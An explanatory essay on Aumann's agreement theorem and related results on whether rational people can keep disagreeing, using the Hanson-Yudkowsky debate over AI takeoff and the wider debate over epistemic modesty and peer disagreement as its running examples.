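# Can rational experts persistently disagree about AI takeoff, and what should onlookers infer?

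## The dispute over AI takeoff and the theorem that rational people should agree

AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond human ability. In late 2008 two writers on the blog *Overcoming Bias* argued at length about how it would go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that an AI able to improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next. He thought this process, which he called FOOM, could take a single project from obscurity to dominance over the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Such a takeoff would be fast, and it would also be local, meaning that one AI or project outruns everyone else.

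Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought machine intelligence might well make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. He was more doubtful that any one project would get far ahead of the rest, because he expected the ability to come from a great many separate innovations, which firms would buy, sell and copy from one another. He and Yudkowsky also reasoned differently. Yudkowsky relied mostly on an inside view, a forecast built from a model of how the particular case works, in this case how a mind would rewrite itself. Hanson preferred an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, such as the faster growth that came with farming and industry.

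Hanson and Yudkowsky never reached agreement. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a live rematch in June 2011, a 2014 post by Hanson called "I Still Don't Get Foom", and another exchange in 2017. Their long disagreement is odd because both men knew of a theorem that rational people who trust each other cannot keep disagreeing. Hanson had published extensions of it. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) worked out what the theorem implies for ordinary arguments, and they thanked Yudkowsky for his comments.

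### Aumann's theorem

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they assign before seeing particular evidence, and their posterior is the set they assign afterwards. A Bayesian moves from prior to posterior by conditioning, which means eliminating the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same beliefs given the same information.

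A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, explains the difference with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose there are two such children, and each can see only the other's forehead. Each sees mud, so each knows that at least one forehead is muddy. But neither knows that the other knows this, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case the other child would see no mud. If a teacher then announces that at least one of them is muddy, she tells them something they both already knew, but she makes it common knowledge. When neither child can say at first whether she is muddy, each can infer that the other sees mud, and therefore that her own forehead is muddy.

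In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different and neither has shown the other any of it.

His framework starts with the state space, a list of every way the world might be. The common prior p gives each state a probability. Each person's information sorts the states into cells, which together form a partition. The person learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own. The four states are HH, HT, TH and TT (Alice's coin comes first), each with prior probability 1/4. Alice's cells are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, and Bob's are {HH, TH} and {HT, TT}.

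To find what is common knowledge, begin with the true state and collect every state Alice cannot rule out. Add every state that Bob could not rule out in any of those, then every state that Alice could not rule out in any of these, and continue until the set stops growing. Call the result P. Whatever is common knowledge holds everywhere in P, and P consists of whole cells of Alice's and equally of whole cells of Bob's. (With the coins, before anyone speaks, P is all four states.)

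The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the event in question, and let it be common knowledge that Alice's posterior is q₁ and Bob's is q₂. Then Alice's posterior is q₁ in every one of her cells inside P. For each such cell Pⱼ, this means

p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ · p(Pⱼ).

Adding these equations over all her cells in P gives

p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P),

so q₁ is just the probability of A given P. The same sum over Bob's cells makes q₂ the probability of A given P. They have one prior and one set P between them, so q₁ = q₂. Alice may know far more than that the truth lies in P, but her posterior is the same whichever cell of P she finds herself in, so it must equal the figure for P as a whole. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence", since the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

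Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as Aumann showed with a small example. Four states, 1 to 4, are equally likely, and the event in question is {1, 4}. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's without being told. The disagreement persists because Bob cannot rule out state 3, in which Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. They can resolve it by announcing their posteriors. Bob's announcement of 1/3 publicly rules out state 4. If Alice then still says 1/2, Bob learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

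In the coin example, suppose both coins land heads and the event is "both heads". Alice sees one head and says 1/2. She would have said 0 if her coin had landed tails, so Bob, who sees that his own coin is heads, now knows the answer and says 1. Alice then moves to 1 as well. If Bob's coin had landed tails, he would have said 0 and Alice would have dropped from 1/2 to 0. If they had averaged their initial opinions instead, they would have wrongly settled on 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. People reach agreement in Aumann's sense by treating each other's opinions as clues to what the other has seen, not by averaging them.

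### How much talk agreement takes

Aumann's theorem applies once two people's posteriors are common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described how two people reach that point. They announce their posteriors in turn, and each revises after hearing the other. Each announcement that carries news splits at least one cell into smaller ones. If there are finitely many cells, the splitting must eventually stop, and the posteriors are then common knowledge, so the two people agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number n, a case can be constructed in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

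Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two people have used everything they know. A LessWrong review of that paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that their numbers match. Both will say 1/6 whatever they rolled, and this is common knowledge, so exchanging estimates tells them nothing, even if both rolled a six. They would have to reveal their rolls to learn more. Such cases are rare, in the sense that slightly uneven dice would make the announcements informative again, but they are a reason not to treat consensus as a sign that all the evidence has been taken into account.

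Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later strengthened the finding about long stubborn exchanges. In *Rational Dialogues*, they proved that any finite sequence of alternating opinions could open a conversation between two rational people with a common prior, as long as nobody contradicts a speaker who has claimed complete certainty. In their worked example, two people say 1/4 to each other four times and then jump together to 3/4. So the sequence of probabilities that Hanson and Yudkowsky gave for FOOM over the years could not by itself prove that either man was irrational.

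A better test looks at what the speakers can predict. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that when two people share a common prior, neither can publicly forecast the direction in which the other will next disagree with them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows how strange this is in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, though intuitively she might expect him to move only to 10%, or perhaps 15% if he thinks well of her. If she could foresee that his answer would lower her estimate, she should have lowered it already.

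This is consistent with the stubborn dialogues. In those constructed exchanges, every repetition surprises the listener, who had expected, on average, that the speaker would come over to the listener's view. A run of surprises is always possible, but the theory rules out two people who can both correctly predict whether the other's estimate will end up above or below their own. In most long disputes, both people can make that prediction. By the 2011 rematch, both men, and anyone who had read the earlier posts, could have predicted which of them would rate FOOM more likely.

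Aaronson showed that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages are enough for two people with a shared prior to bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ under that prior. This number doesn't depend on how much each of them knows. The result refuted his initial conjecture that real people disagree because they run out of time. In the proof, the estimates behave like random walks. While they are more than ε apart, the next message will probably shift one of them by about ε, and a number confined between 0 and 1 can make only about 1/ε² moves of that size before it reaches either end. Cowen and Hanson calculate that after exchanging about a thousand bits, considerably fewer than Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged, two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than ten percentage points.

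Aaronson's result on thinking time is less comforting. He found a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation. The computing time it needs does not grow with how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is not practical. Lack of conversation is therefore a poor excuse for a long disagreement, though limited computing power is a somewhat better one.

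### Are disagreements honest?

Cowen and Hanson argued that most of Aumann's assumptions can be loosened without much harm to his result. John and Mary, who disagree about the age of a car that sped past, need not be certain that they heard each other correctly, because a small doubt permits only a small difference of opinion. They need not be free of bias either. A company full of irrational employees can still issue sensible statements if a clear-headed chief executive treats what they tell her as data and corrects for their irrationality, and a mind might work in the same way. The exception is the common prior, because Bayesians with different priors can disagree openly for ever.

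Theorists hold a full range of positions on whether different priors can be rational. At one extreme, Aumann and the economist John Harsanyi held that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. At the other extreme, a prior is like a taste, and nobody can fault it. But evidence seldom settles a question completely, so if every prior is acceptable, nearly every belief is too, and few people think that.

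Cowen and Hanson asked the easier question of whether people disagree in ways that they would accept in others. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because the disputants systematically break standards of rationality that they profess and apply to everyone else. The word is a little unfair, since people in such a disagreement usually believe what they say.

Cowen and Hanson then consider where priors might come from. If people's priors differ from conception, the difference must be in their DNA, which has far too few bits to encode a separate opinion on every topic. But DNA could encode a self-favoring prior, which is a belief, not based on evidence, that one reasons better than other people. First impressions of a topic also depend on accidents, such as a person's mood or the way somebody first framed it. Each person discounts the accidents that shaped the other's impression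 but not those that shaped their own, so new disagreements keep arising. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field.

Yet people object to self-favoring priors in others. They complain when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager overrules better-qualified engineers. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most people reject self-favoring priors as a standard while relying on them in practice, and that self-deception hides the conflict. They add that fellow academics who understand and accept the theorem still disagree, both with each other and with everyone else.

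How many people are free of the fault? Cowen and Hanson call someone meta-rational if they honestly seek the truth, form opinions as if they understood the theory, and keep to the standards that most people uphold, so that they have no self-favoring prior. Suppose there are N people, a fraction f of whom are meta-rational, and each has C conversations with random others that last long enough for two meta-rational people to recognise each other. There are fN meta-rational people, each of whom meets about fC of their own kind. Each meeting involves two of them, so the expected number of pairs who have stopped disagreeing dishonestly is

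f²CN/2.

For academics, they set N at two million, f at one in ten thousand and C at one thousand, which gives ten pairs. They know of no such pairs, apart from a few guru-follower relationships, and infer that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or unable to find each other.

Cowen and Hanson admit that the estimate is crude, and it probably supports less than they conclude from it. Ten pairs among two million academics would be easy to overlook. The expected number of pairs also depends on the square of f, so it falls very quickly as f shrinks. If f were one in a hundred thousand, there would still be twenty meta-rational academics, but most likely not a single pair. As Cowen and Hanson point out, the broader charge does not apply to anyone prepared to defend self-favoring priors openly and to stop criticising other people for theirs. The conclusion is uncomfortable for everyone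 else, and it applies equally to Hanson and Yudkowsky in their argument with each other, neither of whom could assume that he was the exception.

### Where a different prior could come from

The natural defence is that two sensible people may have different priors. Hanson (2006) tried to rule out this defence in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* by asking what a person must believe about how they got their prior.

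He imagines each person at an earlier stage, before they have any prior at all, when they can still be unsure which priors nature will hand out. The probabilities they would assign at that stage make up their pre-prior, q. Hanson then imposes a consistency requirement that he calls pre-rationality: a person's prior must be what they would get by conditioning their pre-prior on the fact that everyone received the priors they did. For person i and any event E,

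qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

Only the person's own prior appears on the right-hand side, so once they account for it, other people's priors give them no further information about E.

Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one is inclined to think the universe infinite and the other finite. If the first is pre-rational, she cannot hold a different prior from her colleague's and also believe that the two could just as easily have been switched, whatever the size of the universe. Pre-rationality requires that the chance of an infinite universe, given that she holds a particular prior, equal the probability in that prior. If a switch would have made no difference to the universe, that chance is the same whether she holds her own prior or his, so the two priors must agree about the universe's size. To keep her own, she has to believe that she would have received a different prior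 only in situations where the universe was likely to be different, and that his prior was related to the universe's size only through its relation to hers.

Ordinary accounts of where attitudes come from do not support that. If there is a gene for optimism, a brother and sister have the same chance of inheriting it from their parents, and that chance is no different in worlds where optimism is the right attitude. Aaronson gives an informal version of the argument. Some influence, such as a friend or a kindergarten teacher, first made two people's priors diverge. Before that influence they had the same prior, so what looked like a difference in priors is a difference in experience, which Aumann's theorem covers. For takeoff, the requirement would be that whatever disposed one man and not the other to expect FOOM was more likely to do so in a world where FOOM was coming.

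Pre-rationality is a demanding condition, however. *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* records the objection of a critic who supposed that his beliefs would have been much less rational if he had been born in the Dark Ages, and thought that this other self would simply have been mistaken. Such a person is not pre-rational, but it is hard to see what they have done wrong. Hanson conceded that they fail his condition, but replied that he meant to show that people who are not crazy, and who share the belief that none of them is, do not agree to disagree. That claim is narrower, and it leaves each side free to suspect that something went wrong in the process that shaped the other.

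### When nobody can be sure which prior they share

Hanson, Cowen and Aaronson all treat the common prior as the only assumption worth disputing. The philosopher Harvey Lederman disagrees in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, pointing out that Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior. The two people must also have common knowledge of which prior they share. It must be common knowledge, too, that each of them revises their beliefs by conditioning, that each conditions only on truths, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman drops these requirements one at a time and shows that in each case people can openly disagree.

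His simplest case has six states, numbered 1 to 6, and two people, Evens and Odds, who each estimate the probability that the true number is even. Evens starts with equal probabilities and learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the number, so she always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. If it is 1, 2 or 3, he has the same prior as Evens and says 1/3. If it is 4, 5 or 6, he has a different prior, with 4/9 on 5 and 1/9 on each other number, and he again says 1/3. If the true number is 1, the two have the same prior and neither makes a mistake. It is common knowledge that she says 1/2 and he says 1/3, yet they can repeat these figures forever, because he would have said 1/3 whatever the number was and so she learns nothing from his figure.

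Lederman's next pair, Leo and Ulrich, have common knowledge that they share a prior, which Evens and Odds lack. They also have common knowledge that each conditions correctly. Still, one says 2/3 and the other 1/2, because there are two priors they might share and it is not common knowledge which one they do. Lederman thinks this is a reasonable state to be in. He is not certain whether the uniquely rational prior puts the physical hypothesis of supersymmetry above or below one half, and he thinks anyone who was certain would be overconfident. In a further example, two people stay at 1/3 and 1/2 even though both reason correctly, because one of them would have reasoned badly in other circumstances that the other cannot rule out.

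Lederman grants that these finite cases feel artificial, and they depend on announcements that happen to carry no information. The doubts in them are also large, since Evens initially assigns a 50% probability to Odds having a different prior from hers. If Cowen and Hanson are right that small doubts allow only small differences, a wide and lasting disagreement over FOOM would require serious doubt about how the other man thinks. Such doubt is not far-fetched between an economist and an AI theorist who disagree about how to make a forecast. It also need not involve a self-favoring prior, and to that extent Lederman weakens the charge of dishonesty.

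When two experts go on disagreeing in full view of each other, then, at least one of these conditions has failed:

- They are giving probabilities for the same event. A "fast" takeoff may mean weeks to one of them and a decade to the other.
- Each reports what he really believes, and the other trusts him to.
- They have exchanged actual opinions, and for long enough that their current opinions are common knowledge. Trading arguments without ever stating a probability may not achieve this.
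- Each conditions only on truths and knows what he knows, and this is common knowledge.
- Each revises his beliefs by conditioning on what he learns, and this is common knowledge too. It fails as soon as one of them suspects the other of wishful thinking, even if the suspicion is wrong.
- They have the same prior, with no extra credit for their own judgment built into it.
- It is common knowledge between them which prior that is.

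## The arguments for and against deferring to people who disagree

When two people have disagreed openly for years, Aumann's theorem implies that something has gone wrong, but each can still believe that the other is at fault. Hanson argued on *Overcoming Bias* that this belief is rarely justified. In *You Are Never Entitled to Your Opinion*, he says that beliefs, unlike desires, are about the world, so people should believe their best available estimate. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he argues that when two equally thoughtful and well-qualified people have studied the same question and reached different answers, each may know things that the other doesn't, and neither has a good reason to prefer their own first analysis. Feeling obviously right is no help, because people who are wrong feel that too, so anyone who goes on disagreeing needs separate evidence that they are the better judge.

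In a 2009 post (reprinted in *Our Thinking*), Hanson suggested that people overlook this because they explain their own conclusions by arguments and evidence, but other people's by crude traits such as schooling or self-interest. A well-educated man who defends education thinks his uneducated opponent criticizes it because he lacks it, and it hardly occurs to him that he may be praising it because he has it. Since he knows that self-interest can bias anyone, he wrongly assumes that he has already corrected for it.

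A year later Hanson drew on four psychological studies in which a stranger's opinion swayed people who were thinking about an issue concretely, while those thinking about it abstractly relied on values they already held. If this is generally true, people will listen to each other least on large, remote questions such as AI takeoff.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that people should give their own reasoning no extra weight merely because it is theirs. Yudkowsky argued against one version of it, the Modesty Argument, in 2006. In this version, two people who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons should each move towards the other's estimate until they agree.

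Yudkowsky accepted Aumann's theorem but denied that it supports this advice. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but a person who invents five matching maps without looking at the city has learned nothing about it. Ideal reasoners agree because each is trying to be accurate, and people who aim directly at agreement skip the process that makes agreement valuable.

Yudkowsky conceded that there is a mathematical argument for compromise. Suppose a claim is true, and one person gives it 99% and another 1%. Their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.9801, an average of 0.49. If both move to 50%, each has an error of 0.25, so the average falls. But the error of the person who started at 99% is now 2,500 times larger. Yudkowsky thought that a biologist who made this bargain with a creationist would be doing the creationist a favour, and that the bargain would give the biologist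 no reason to doubt evolution.

Defenders of modesty reply that the creationist also thinks he is right. Yudkowsky answered that people who are dreaming often believe they are awake, but someone who is awake doesn't therefore have to wonder whether they are dreaming. In 2017 he spelled out the rule he was objecting to, under which people judge their reliability from one broad fact about themselves and ignore everything more specific. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, a wide-awake person following the rule could be only 67% sure of being awake. The first superintelligent machine, following the same rule, would conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, since nearly everyone who has believed themselves superintelligent so far has been deluded.

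Yudkowsky gave the everyday example of George, a Verizon customer who argued with five levels of customer support without finding anyone who understood the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents. Yudkowsky did not think their disagreement should have made George doubt his arithmetic.

Hanson replied in the comments that he could criticise a disagreement without having a formula for resolving it, just as he could criticise someone who gave a claim a 30% chance of being true and a 90% chance of being false. He accepted that one side is sometimes plainly right, but he wanted to know which features identify such cases, because people are far too quick to think they are in one. He suspected, for example, that most customers who argue with Verizon are wrong.

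Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, proposed looking for outside signs of competence, which can be checked without first settling the question in dispute. A superintelligent machine could demonstrate its abilities in a way that a deluded patient could not. Creationists on average know less science than their opponents, and most of the well-informed ones grew up under strong social pressure to believe. George might have had test scores showing he was good at mathematics, while the support staff were all reading from the same computer system and had reason not to admit a costly mistake.

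Shulman's answer works well for cases like creationists and telephone bills. It is less useful for AI takeoff, where both of the original disputants were clever, well read and familiar with the literature on bias. Cowen and Hanson had made a similar suggestion, to look for observable signs of self-deception and disagree only with people who show more of them than oneself. But someone with a self-favoring prior is likely to misread the signs.

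### How a disagreement moves to the question of trust

In 2008 Yudkowsky worked out how two people who treat each other's opinions as evidence might still get stuck. Alice has some evidence about how a fair coin landed. She says that the chance of heads is 80%, which is odds of 4:1. Bob, whose evidence is independent of hers, hears this and answers 25%, or 1:3. The odds on a fair coin start at 1:1, and each person's evidence multiplies them. If Bob took Alice's evidence at full strength, his own must be worth 1:12, because

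4:1 × 1:12 = 4:12 = 1:3.

Bob's answer then already combines everything that the two of them know, and Alice should adopt it.

But Bob may have trusted her less than that. Perhaps Alice's arguments first struck her as worth 40:1, and she cut this to 4:1 to allow for her own failings. Bob thinks that she should have cut it to 2:1. In that case his own evidence is worth only 1:6, since 2:1 × 1:6 is also 1:3. If Alice accepts his evidence in full but stands by her own 4:1, she gets

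4:1 × 1:6 = 4:6,

which is a 40% chance of heads. She says 40% and he says 25%, although neither doubts what the other has seen. They are now arguing about how far to discount Alice.

Two people who disagree may also disagree about how reliable one of them is. To settle that, they would have to decide which of them is better at judging people's reliability, and Yudkowsky thought that such arguments soon turn into amateur psychoanalysis. People usually end them by saying that the other side's arguments are plainly bad, or that the other side has not taken in theirs. Yudkowsky pointed out that creationists say the same about scientists, and he advised against relying on either defence unless outsiders could see that it was true. Hal Finney, who wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, thought it was a weak defence to say that the other side had not taken in your arguments. He reasoned that a sensible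 person who knows that you disagree and still won't move probably has strong reasons, whether or not he has studied yours.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could not honestly promise to walk into a room with Hanson and stay there until they agreed about the Singularity, meaning the arrival of superhuman AI. He trusted Hanson, but not that much, and he doubted that Hanson trusted him enough either. He had seen people use a procedure inspired by Aumann only once, with $20 at stake, when he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a spare banknote after sharing a taxi. Bostrom thought there was a 15% chance that the note was his, and Yudkowsky thought there was a 20% chance that it was his own, so they split the money in that ratio, $8.57 to $11.43.

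Swapping arguments instead of probabilities may not help much. According to *Say More, Justify Less*, an essay on collective rationality, people's beliefs often rest on a lot of half-forgotten evidence that they have weighed by intuition and cannot pass on. Its author was not surprised that Hanson and Yudkowsky failed to agree about AI, because there is little evidence of how reliable anyone's judgments about the distant future are. Without such evidence, Alice and Bob cannot tell whether 4:1 or 2:1 is the right discount.

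### When experts have little reason to be right

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) describes as partly a defence of Yudkowsky's arrogance. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts two ways of deciding when a person can expect to do something unusually well. A modest person asks how people like themselves usually fare against experts. Yudkowsky prefers to ask how the experts' institutions work and whether anyone in them gains by being right.

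Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who finds a mistake in them can make money by correcting it. Many other institutions offer no such reward. Hanson's review, *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), calls this part of the book excellent and adds simpler examples. Officials choose the wording of road signs partly to please residents who want less traffic, so a driver with a map can often find a better route. Investment advisers recommend active trading too often, and a client can ignore them and buy an index fund.

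However, a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns against concluding from one bad incentive that an outsider can do better. A field may serve the public badly and still be full of able people competing for the same prizes, in which case an amateur will find few easy improvements.

Yudkowsky also suspected that much of modesty's appeal comes from status. People are indignant when someone dares to disagree with Einstein, but someone who gets the value of *e* wrong is just told he made a mistake. He thought the indignation serves to keep people in their place and has nothing to do with truth. He may be right about the motive, but a rule that people follow for status could still make them more accurate. His more relevant complaint was that he had not seen modest people outperform others, and he said he would take modesty very seriously if he did.

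Yudkowsky does defer to a few people. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed. Yudkowsky was struck less by the failure than by having wrongly judged himself more likely to be right, even though Salamon had understood his reasons and still disagreed. Afterwards he avoided lasting disagreements with her. He extended a similar courtesy to Bostrom but did not mention Hanson.

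Hanson mainly objected that the book's argument about institutions does not support its advice about disputes. Bad incentives explain how a person can beat official advice by acting for themselves, but not how a reader can tell which of two disputing experts is right. Hanson argued that to do that reliably, the reader must be a better judge than the experts. Yudkowsky pointed to his knowledge of Bayes' rule and his practice in avoiding known biases. Hanson answered that nobody had shown that these identify the people who turn out to be right. He also noted that Yudkowsky seems, in the book, to credit his own circle with caring more about truth than other people do, which most sides claim in most disputes.

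Hanson's standard for disagreeing with experts was probably too strict. An outsider who isn't the better judge can still have something to add, if the experts haven't already taken all of it into account. But that would usually justify only a small move away from the experts' view, and Yudkowsky wanted to defend large ones.

Hanson later took a position between the two. In *On Disagreement, Again* he allows people to reject the consensus of equally expert people if they can identify a strong, specific way that the topic disables most people's judgment. For example, his wife can be sure that he is snoring when he, half asleep, denies it. A strong social reward for holding a particular belief can disable judgment in a similar way. He also makes an exception for a specialist who knows nearly as much as anyone alive but has no credentials to prove it. He suggests that people who think their intelligence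 or training entitles them to disagree check whether they reliably defer to those with more of both.

### A defence of strong modesty

Gregory Lewis, who was then studying catastrophic biological risks, published a long defence of modesty in October 2017, shortly before Yudkowsky's book came out in full. He argued that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of an epistemic peer, meaning someone as well informed and as able to judge the question.

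In Lewis's main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are peers and have told each other all their reasons. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because they have no reason to trust one over the other. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. Adam's observations have already shaped his 80%, so if he lets them pull him above 60%, he is counting them twice.

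If people's errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the typical error of an average of *n* opinions is the typical individual error divided by √*n*. Averaging ten opinions cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Opinions about AI are unlikely to meet these conditions. People who have read the same few authors don't have fully independent opinions, so averaging them reduces the error by less, and it cannot remove a bias that they all share.

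Lewis acknowledged that averaging also fails when people's evidence is separate, as in the two-coin example. Suppose Adam is 95% sure and Beatrice, from entirely different evidence, is 94.9% sure. Averaging would make Adam slightly less confident. But if both started at even odds, then by Bayes' rule they should multiply their current odds, 19:1 and about 18.6:1, which makes them more than 99.7% sure. Lewis's averages are best read as a rough guide for people who have already shared their evidence.

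Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort professional economics, but it also distorts amateur economics, and the professionals still know more. He gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. Economists know that argument, yet a survey of 38 of them found them fairly evenly divided, so the student has probably not noticed something that half of them missed.

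In a later exchange, Lewis narrowed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to two claims: that expert opinion is often bad enough for a careful outsider to beat, and that outsiders can reliably tell when it is. He especially doubted the second. The successful contrarians he knew of did better than chance but, like venture capitalists, still lost most of their bets. One of his critics cited the record of Yudkowsky's circle as good evidence against modesty, but Lewis thought that record contained one large success, on AI, and little else. Ben Garfinkel later criticised the same record in detail.

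Yudkowsky also challenged an advocate of modesty to explain why he didn't believe in God, since most of humanity does. "Just no," the man replied, and Yudkowsky took this as an admission that everybody trusts their own judgment somewhere. Lewis applied modesty more consistently and put the chance that God exists at about 10%. He gave little weight to the number of believers, because most did not form the belief independently, and more weight to the fact that better-informed people tend to be atheists.

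But that answer depends on whom one counts, and Lewis admitted that this choice can be very hard. Before the first rockets, someone who wanted to know whether space travel was possible might have asked astronomers. Astronomers and rocket engineers agreed about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need. The dispute was over whether anyone could produce that acceleration, and astronomers were not experts on that. The more carefully a person works out whose opinion is relevant, the closer they come to studying the question itself.

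It is especially hard for onlookers to know which experts to defer to about takeoff. Economists know how innovations spread between firms, and AI researchers know more about what limits a learning system. To choose between them, an onlooker must first decide which kind of knowledge matters more, which was a large part of Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement. When the experts are divided and nobody can tell which camp is more reliable, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer.

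Modesty may also be self-defeating. Lewis found that only a minority of the philosophers who study knowledge, and of his more intelligent friends, accept views like his, so a modest person should apparently give modesty up. He chose not to apply the principle to itself, and conceded that this was inelegant.

### Peers who disagree

Philosophers have debated the same question using smaller examples. The best known comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007), in which five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks both should obviously become much less confident, and should probably treat the two answers as about equally likely.

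Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that the disagreement itself may be a reason to stop treating the other person as equally reliable. If two weather forecasters study the same data, and one says 55% and the other 45%, the first can reason that the second has misjudged the data and is, at least on this occasion, less reliable. Richard Foley similarly held that a conflict of opinion can by itself cancel the trust one person would otherwise place in another.

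Christensen replies that the disagreement is just as much evidence against the first forecaster. If two identical watches with equally good records show 4:10 and 4:20, wearing one is no reason to trust it over the other. Before looking at the data, both forecasters would have said that if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. Each also knew then that they would have a convincing argument for their own figure, so having one now is not new evidence that they are right.

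Christensen draws from this a principle of independence. A person should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, and should move towards the other person's view to the extent that the two are equally likely to have made the mistake. This applies even when the person is very confident. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and each entry is the sum of three numbers printed on the ticket. Someone adds them up, finds no match and is 99.9999% sure that the ticket has lost. If the friend then adds them up and says she has won, that confidence should collapse, because either of them could have made a slip.

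The principle sometimes allows people to keep their original view. If the friend in the restaurant had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill, nobody would need to take her answer seriously. According to Christensen, this is because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it.

Kelly also had a deeper worry that the original evidence should still count for something. Suppose the weather data really do support 55%. If both forecasters move to 50%, the one who read the data correctly ends up with the same estimate as the one who misread them, and, oddly, what the data showed no longer affects what either should believe. But the forecaster who misread the data also thinks they support his estimate, so even if Kelly is right about what the evidence supports, that doesn't give either forecaster a way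 to use it.

Adam Elga made a proposal close to Christensen's. He held that a person's confidence after a disagreement should equal the chance they would have given themselves of being right if they had considered such a disagreement beforehand. He thought this lets people stay more confident in disputes about politics and morals than in disputes about a restaurant bill. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many connected questions, so they never regarded each other as peers on the subject. Hanson and Yudkowsky fit this description fairly well, since they also disagreed about how to make forecasts. But if people may count these connected disagreements against each other, those who differ most have the least reason to listen to each other. Ruling the connected disagreements out would leave almost no way to judge who is a peer.

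Some philosophers think deferring is worse than holding firm. Peter van Inwagen pointed out that equally qualified philosophers disagree about nearly every major thesis in their subject, so a philosopher who always deferred to peers would have hardly any philosophical opinions. Machuca (2024), in *Disagreement*, still focuses on this threat of scepticism. Christensen was willing to accept much doubt, and saw other people's opinions as a chance to correct one's own errors.

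### Reporting impressions and acting on beliefs

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, often use a compromise that Hal Finney's posts helped to popularise in 2008. They distinguish their impression, which is what they would believe from their own reasoning alone, from their all-things-considered belief, which also takes other people's opinions into account. They report their impression, or preferably both, and act on their all-things-considered belief.

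Lewis shows how this prevents people from counting an opinion more than once. Adam's impression is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are each 40%, so the average is about 53%. If Beatrice instead hears Adam first, moves to 60% and reports only that, Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40% to get 60%. He has counted Adam's opinion twice, once directly and once through Beatrice. In a large community that follows a few prominent thinkers, the same error could make a view held by two or three people look like a broad consensus.

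The compromise also answers the complaint that modest people would never discover anything. The economist Scott Sumner says that he argues for his own view of monetary policy to push his profession towards the truth, but that if someone made him dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Similarly, Hanson and Yudkowsky could have defended opposite impressions of FOOM indefinitely without contradicting Aumann's theorem, which concerns only what people believe after taking each other's views into account.

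Yudkowsky rejected that approach as doublethink, because it meant maintaining a view while thinking it probably wrong, on the grounds that this might help to find the truth later. He had met scientists who claimed to accept modesty and then found a reason to pursue their favourite theory exactly as before. He thought that if they had really accepted it, their hopes of success should have shrunk by orders of magnitude and their plans should have changed.

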